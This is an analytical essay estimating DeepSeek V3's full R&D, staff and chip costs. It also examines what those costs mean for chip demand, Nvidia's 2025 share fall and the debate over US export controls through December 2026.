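As an illustration only, suppose that V3's final run took the same share of DeepSeek's R&D compute as final runs did at MiniMax, Z.ai or OpenAI. Dividing the run's $5.576 million cost by each company's share gives a total of $25 million for MiniMax's share, $45 million for Z.ai's and $58 million for OpenAI's. These totals include the final run, so the R&D compute left out would have cost $19–53 million. Lambert's estimate of $11–22 million for experiments is lower, as expected, because he counted only those for pre-training.

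DeepSeek's R&D compute for a whole year would be higher, because the shares compare a year's spending with all the models it produced, and V3 was not DeepSeek's only release. In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, which has 21 billion active parameters and was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times tokens, so V2 took a little under a third of V3's compute, or about $1.7 million at V3's utilisation and price. Including V2 raises the range to $32–76 million for the year, not counting R1 or the smaller models for code and images.

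The chip counts set an upper limit on how much computing DeepSeek could have used. At $2 an hour, the low count of 6,200 H100-equivalents provides about $108 million of chip time in a year, and SemiAnalysis's fleet provides about $430 million. Either fleet could have supplied the $32–76 million of computing estimated for R&D. That work would have taken up a large part of the smaller fleet but less than a fifth of the larger one, with the rest free for trading, serving users or standing idle. Resolving the dispute over 50,000 chips would therefore not establish what V3 cost.

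DeepSeek may also have needed fewer experiments than OpenAI. Denain and Wu explain that a company behind the leaders can skip much of the exploration by learning from publications and rumours which ideas work, or by training on the output of the leaders' models. Participants in the Chinese discussion put the saving at a factor of ten. On this view, final training runs should take up a larger share of a follower's R&D compute, so the total R&D compute behind V3 would have cost less. If the share were half, for example, the total would be $11 million.

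The data give this argument mixed support. MiniMax fits it, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. Z.ai doesn't fit, because it also trailed the leaders but had a share close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion from data on three companies.

DeepSeek was catching up with US labs on what its models could do, but it invented much of the method that made them cheap. SemiAnalysis reports that V3's form of attention took a team several months and a lot of GPU time to develop. DeepSeek could not have copied that from a competitor, so I doubt that following other labs saved it anywhere near a factor of ten.

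None of these totals includes staff. SemiAnalysis put the headcount at about 150, with alleged offers of more than $1.3 million for the most promising candidates. Lambert thought the staff could easily cost over $10 million a year, nearly twice the price of V3's final run. Data is a further cost. In the unauthenticated transcript that The Low Down translated, Liang says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data because the company could not afford to buy as much high-quality labelling as US labs do. The cost of that work falls under salaries, so a compute budget would not include it. Liang was describing 2026, and the practice may have been less common when DeepSeek built V3.

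Liang also seems to think of training costs in these wider terms. According to the minutes that Zhang saw, Liang told investors that the largest models now have about 800 billion active parameters, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding on computing power. The round had raised about $7.4 billion. At V3's GPU utilisation and price per GPU-hour, the final training run for a model that size on V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would cost about $260 million. A longer run would cost more, but his remark is hard to understand unless he was including the cost of buying a cluster and running preliminary experiments.

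### What a stock-market listing could reveal

DeepSeek's accounts would replace much of this guesswork, and the company is preparing for a possible listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. It has hired the brokerage CITIC Securities to help and plans to appoint its first chief financial officer, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026). In September CITIC was examining the company's books but had not yet signed a formal agreement to guide the listing, according to *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

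No public filing yet shows DeepSeek's spending. Bloomberg's sources expected the company to finish its financial statements by the end of December and apply for an IPO around the new year, according to a summary in 华尔街见闻's *报道：Deepseek准备最快今年申请IPO*. In late November, 虎嗅网's *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛* (2026) still described the IPO as in preparation.

A prospectus would probably cover 2024, the year DeepSeek released V3, because STAR Market applicants normally submit three years of accounts. It might still not show the full cost. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek's work until early 2026, and if the fund also owned the chips, DeepSeek's accounts may show only what it paid to use them, which could be less than the chips cost.

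## Drawing conclusions about chip demand and export controls

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 16.86%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Fortune's *DeepSeek what it means for tech stocks, AI startups* (2025) reported that Broadcom, another chip company, fell by over 19%. Many investors had reasoned that if a lab could train a model like V3 for $6 million, the industry would need far fewer chips than it was ordering.

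The cost figure can't have been the only trigger for the fall in Nvidia's share price, because DeepSeek had published it a month earlier. The new developments in late January were R1 and the DeepSeek app, which had just overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the US. Amodei called the fall "baffling". Nvidia praised R1 as an example of "Test Time Scaling", in which a model gives better answers when it computes for longer, which takes more chips.

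Bank of America made the final-run objection the next day, calling the $5.58 million claim "misleading", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The objection corrects the headlines well but only partly answers the investors, because US labs run experiments too. If total R&D compute is five times the final run at both DeepSeek and a US lab, DeepSeek still needs the same fraction of the US lab's chips. The objection reduces DeepSeek's apparent advantage only for people who had compared its final run with a US lab's whole budget.

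### Cheaper training and total chip use

The other reply to the investors is the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for the cheaper power. For AI, if the chip time needed for a given result falls to a quarter, total chip use still rises if people want more than four times as many results. A higher true cost for V3 would mean a smaller gain in efficiency, but it wouldn't change how strongly demand responds to such gains.

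Amodei argues that when training gets cheaper, labs spend as much as before, or more, to train a more capable model, because better models are so valuable. This fits the record before V3, when efficiency and chip use rose together for years. Gregory Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by CSIS, cites Epoch AI's estimates that algorithms were improving about 3x a year while computing resources grew 4.6x a year.

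Chip rental prices also rose after R1. SemiAnalysis thought the Jevons paradox was overhyped but closer to reality than the idea of a chip glut, and wrote that DeepSeek's models had already affected H100 and H200 prices. Allen reports that H100 rents on Amazon's cloud spiked as customers adopted DeepSeek's models. The models are free to download, but running them takes a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, V3 needs 671 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H100s. A company that wanted to run its own copy had to rent more than one such server, or one with H200s, which have more memory.

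A spike in chip rental prices shows that people wanted to run a popular new model, but not that efficiency raises total demand. A free model that had cost $500 million to train could have caused the same spike.

Spending on AI also kept growing. According to Allen, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in 2025, nearly 50% more than in 2024. Demand was still strong enough in the quarter to 25 October 2026 for Nvidia to sell $2.4 billion of its older Hopper chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

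So the prediction that cheap training would soon shrink the chip market was wrong. But that doesn't necessarily mean DeepSeek caused any of the growth. Spending was rising before V3, and the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project was already public when Nvidia's shares fell. The companies also had more users to serve and reasoning models that need more computing per answer. We would need to know what they would have spent without DeepSeek to tell whether it contributed, and its methods might even have slowed the growth.

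### The case against the export controls

Two days after the market fall, John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that the US controls may be speeding up China's AI progress. He reasoned that engineers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them efficiently, whereas DeepSeek's engineers had to do more with fewer. He expects China to make its own leading chips eventually and then have both the hardware and the efficient methods. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom Allen quotes, likewise wrote that the US had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation.

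Villasenor's argument depends on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate. The objection that the $6 million covers only the final training run doesn't refute it, because he is arguing about how efficiently DeepSeek trained V3, and Erdil checked the reported GPU-hours and found them plausible.

Critics also argue that US export controls failed to keep China away from the frontier, because DeepSeek trained a near-frontier model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. This argument doesn't depend on scarcity having helped DeepSeek. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes roughly this position. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that they didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model far more cheaply than its US competitors.

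Some direct evidence suggests that the controls shaped V3. Allen cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who noticed that many of DeepSeek's improvements are ideal for chips with slow links, the H800's main handicap. DeepSeek's communication code is the obvious example. But V3's mixture-of-experts design, one of the main reasons it was cheap, increases the traffic between chips, so a company that cared only about slow links would have had good reason to avoid it. The controls therefore explain the communication code much better than they explain the model's design.

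### The replies

Amodei, who supports tighter controls, argued that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than the major US labs. Starting from reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, he guessed that those labs had only about 2–3 times as many. He concluded that the controls were not the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations.

He also argued that the controls are meant to deny China millions of chips, not a few tens of thousands. He thought millions would be necessary for AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", which he expected in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. On this argument, efficiency makes the controls more important, because each chip is worth more to whoever has it.

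Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), mostly blame slow rule-making. The October 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and link speed, so Nvidia could keep selling in China by slowing the links. Lin and Heim say the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but didn't ban the H800 until October 2023. According to Allen, Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China over roughly that year, although some of that was for chips with little use in AI.

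Lin and Heim also doubt that scarcity helps on balance, because it limits experiments as well as waste. If less computing power led to better innovation, they argue, startups with few chips would be leading the field. Allen adds that every major lab was already pursuing efficiency, and that China's progress should be compared with how far it would have got without controls. In response to Villasenor's complaint that controls reduce US companies' sales, Allen says Nvidia couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so any chip it didn't sell to China went to another buyer, usually in the US.

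Nobody can observe a China without controls, which weakens Allen's comparison. Whatever DeepSeek releases, a defender of the controls can say that China would otherwise have been further ahead. Critics also point to the longer term. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* accepts the case for denying China the best chips but says China responded with an all-out effort to develop its own. Allen concedes part of this, writing that controls can at best slow China's efforts.

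### Would earlier rules have stopped V3?

Lin and Heim write that if the H800 had been banned earlier, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s. An H100 has 6.7 times the computing power of an H20. If computing power were the only limit, V3's two-month training run would have taken about a year on 2,048 H20s, and finishing it in two months would have required about 13,700.

But DeepSeek could also have used High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, which predated the controls. At the 23% utilisation of the V3 run, those chips could have done V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about 53 days. The run might have gone worse on older hardware, and it would have displaced other work. Still, DeepSeek could probably have done a run of V3's size even if the US had written perfect rules in October 2022.

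V3's training run was small enough to do on chips bought before the export controls existed. Critics of the controls therefore can't infer much from it about controls in general, and defenders can't attribute V3 to the H800 loophole alone.

### What depends on the chip count

Several of Amodei's replies depend on SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 chips, while others would hold for almost any plausible fleet size. The table compares that estimate with the low count from the Chinese discussion, about 6,200 H100-equivalents.

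| Amodei's claim | With SemiAnalysis's 50,000 chips | With the low count |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek was not much more constrained than US labs | Doubtful: 4–6 times less computing power than xAI's Colossus | Wrong: 16–24 times less |
| DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from US labs' | Doubtful | Wrong |
| The mix of chips shows that loopholes are closing | Partly supported | No support |
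| Labs spend efficiency gains on better models | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| The controls are meant to deny China millions of chips | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The first row starts from Amodei's statement that 50,000 chips was 2–3 times fewer than in Colossus, the main cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI. That puts Colossus at 100,000–150,000 chips, which the table treats as H100s. DeepSeek's supposed 50,000 equal only about 24,500 H100s. Amodei had earlier said "50,000 H100's" in interviews. He corrected this in a footnote and added that it didn't change the situation much, but it cuts the computing power by half. (H20s are better at generating text than this suggests, which matters for serving users and for RL.)

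His claim about spending has a similar problem. DeepSeek and High-Flyer would have spread the $1 billion he cites for the chips over several years, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 alone.

Amodei also saw the mix of chips as a sign that the controls were "working and adapting", arguing that DeepSeek would otherwise have had only H100s. H20s, which were still legal to export to China, made up 60% of the chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate but only 18% of the computing power. H800s, which Nvidia could sell there until October 2023, made up 41% of the computing power, and H100s, which were never legal to export there, made up the other 41%. If SemiAnalysis was right, most of DeepSeek's computing power came from chips that were sold before the rules banned them or were possibly smuggled. SemiAnalysis called the lag in export controls "the key" to DeepSeek's large cluster.

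A large fleet therefore weakens Villasenor's account of success under scarcity, but it also suggests that chips got past the controls. A small fleet suggests that the controls limited DeepSeek's chip supply, but V3 then shows how much a company can do within those limits.

Liang's statements fit the smaller fleet better. In July 2024 he said that money had never been the problem for DeepSeek, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were. He had no plans to raise money at the time, so he wasn't trying to persuade investors to pay for chips. In the unconfirmed 2026 minutes that Zhang of Yicai described, Liang called resources the biggest gap with the US and said DeepSeek had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of the leading US companies' computing power. He also put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind them, compared with 3 to 6 months in its V4 report. Even by his account,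 the controls don't fully explain the gap, because he also said that China invests less capital in AI.

### How DeepSeek got its chips

DeepSeek says it trained V3 and R1 on H800s. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company also had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s, according to CTV News.

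Neither side has published conclusive evidence. The official was anonymous, and Nvidia had a commercial interest in avoiding tighter controls. Allen points out that DeepSeek would also have a reason to hide any H100s. He thinks V3's design is good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, but the design can't rule out other chips elsewhere in the company. DeepSeek could also have used some H100s in data centres abroad, since SemiAnalysis wrote only that DeepSeek had "access" to them and that its fleet was spread across different locations to some extent.

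More serious allegations concern later models. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing a model with smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The chips reportedly went to data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, passed inspection, and were then shipped to China in pieces. A senior Trump administration official made a similar claim about DeepSeek's forthcoming model in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). Even if true, these allegations are not evidence about how DeepSeek trained V3, which it released in 2024.

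Amodei claimed that smuggling can't reach a large scale, and he thought a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis now estimates more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Including its share of the server and cooling, an H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts and a Blackwell about 2, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. If most of these were smuggled, Amodei was too optimistic. However, they would be spread across many companies and still fall short of the "millions" he expected several US companies to have.

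### US rules in December 2026

US policy has both loosened and tightened since V3. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for the H200 and less advanced chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires that an independent US laboratory test the chips, that sales not delay orders from US customers, and that total shipments of a chip to China and Macau not exceed half of what US customers have received. In principle, Nvidia could now apply to sell DeepSeek H100s, which DeepSeek allegedly obtained illegally before.

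The US approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing then restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on US technology. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Those chips have about 24 times the computing power that SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek had in 2025. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, without giving a reason. A shortage of chips in China is no longer clear evidence that US controls work, because Beijing is also restricting imports.

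Washington has meanwhile tightened the rules for chips outside China. In May it confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November covers renting chips, one of the loopholes Villasenor had identified in January 2025. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s would be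 well over the threshold.

Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US companies.

Congress may go further. Lawmakers have agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had already denounced the plan in July. One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Act was not yet law in early December. The Commerce Department already refuses licences by default for chips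 above the H200's level, so the Act would mainly stop the administration from making exceptions.
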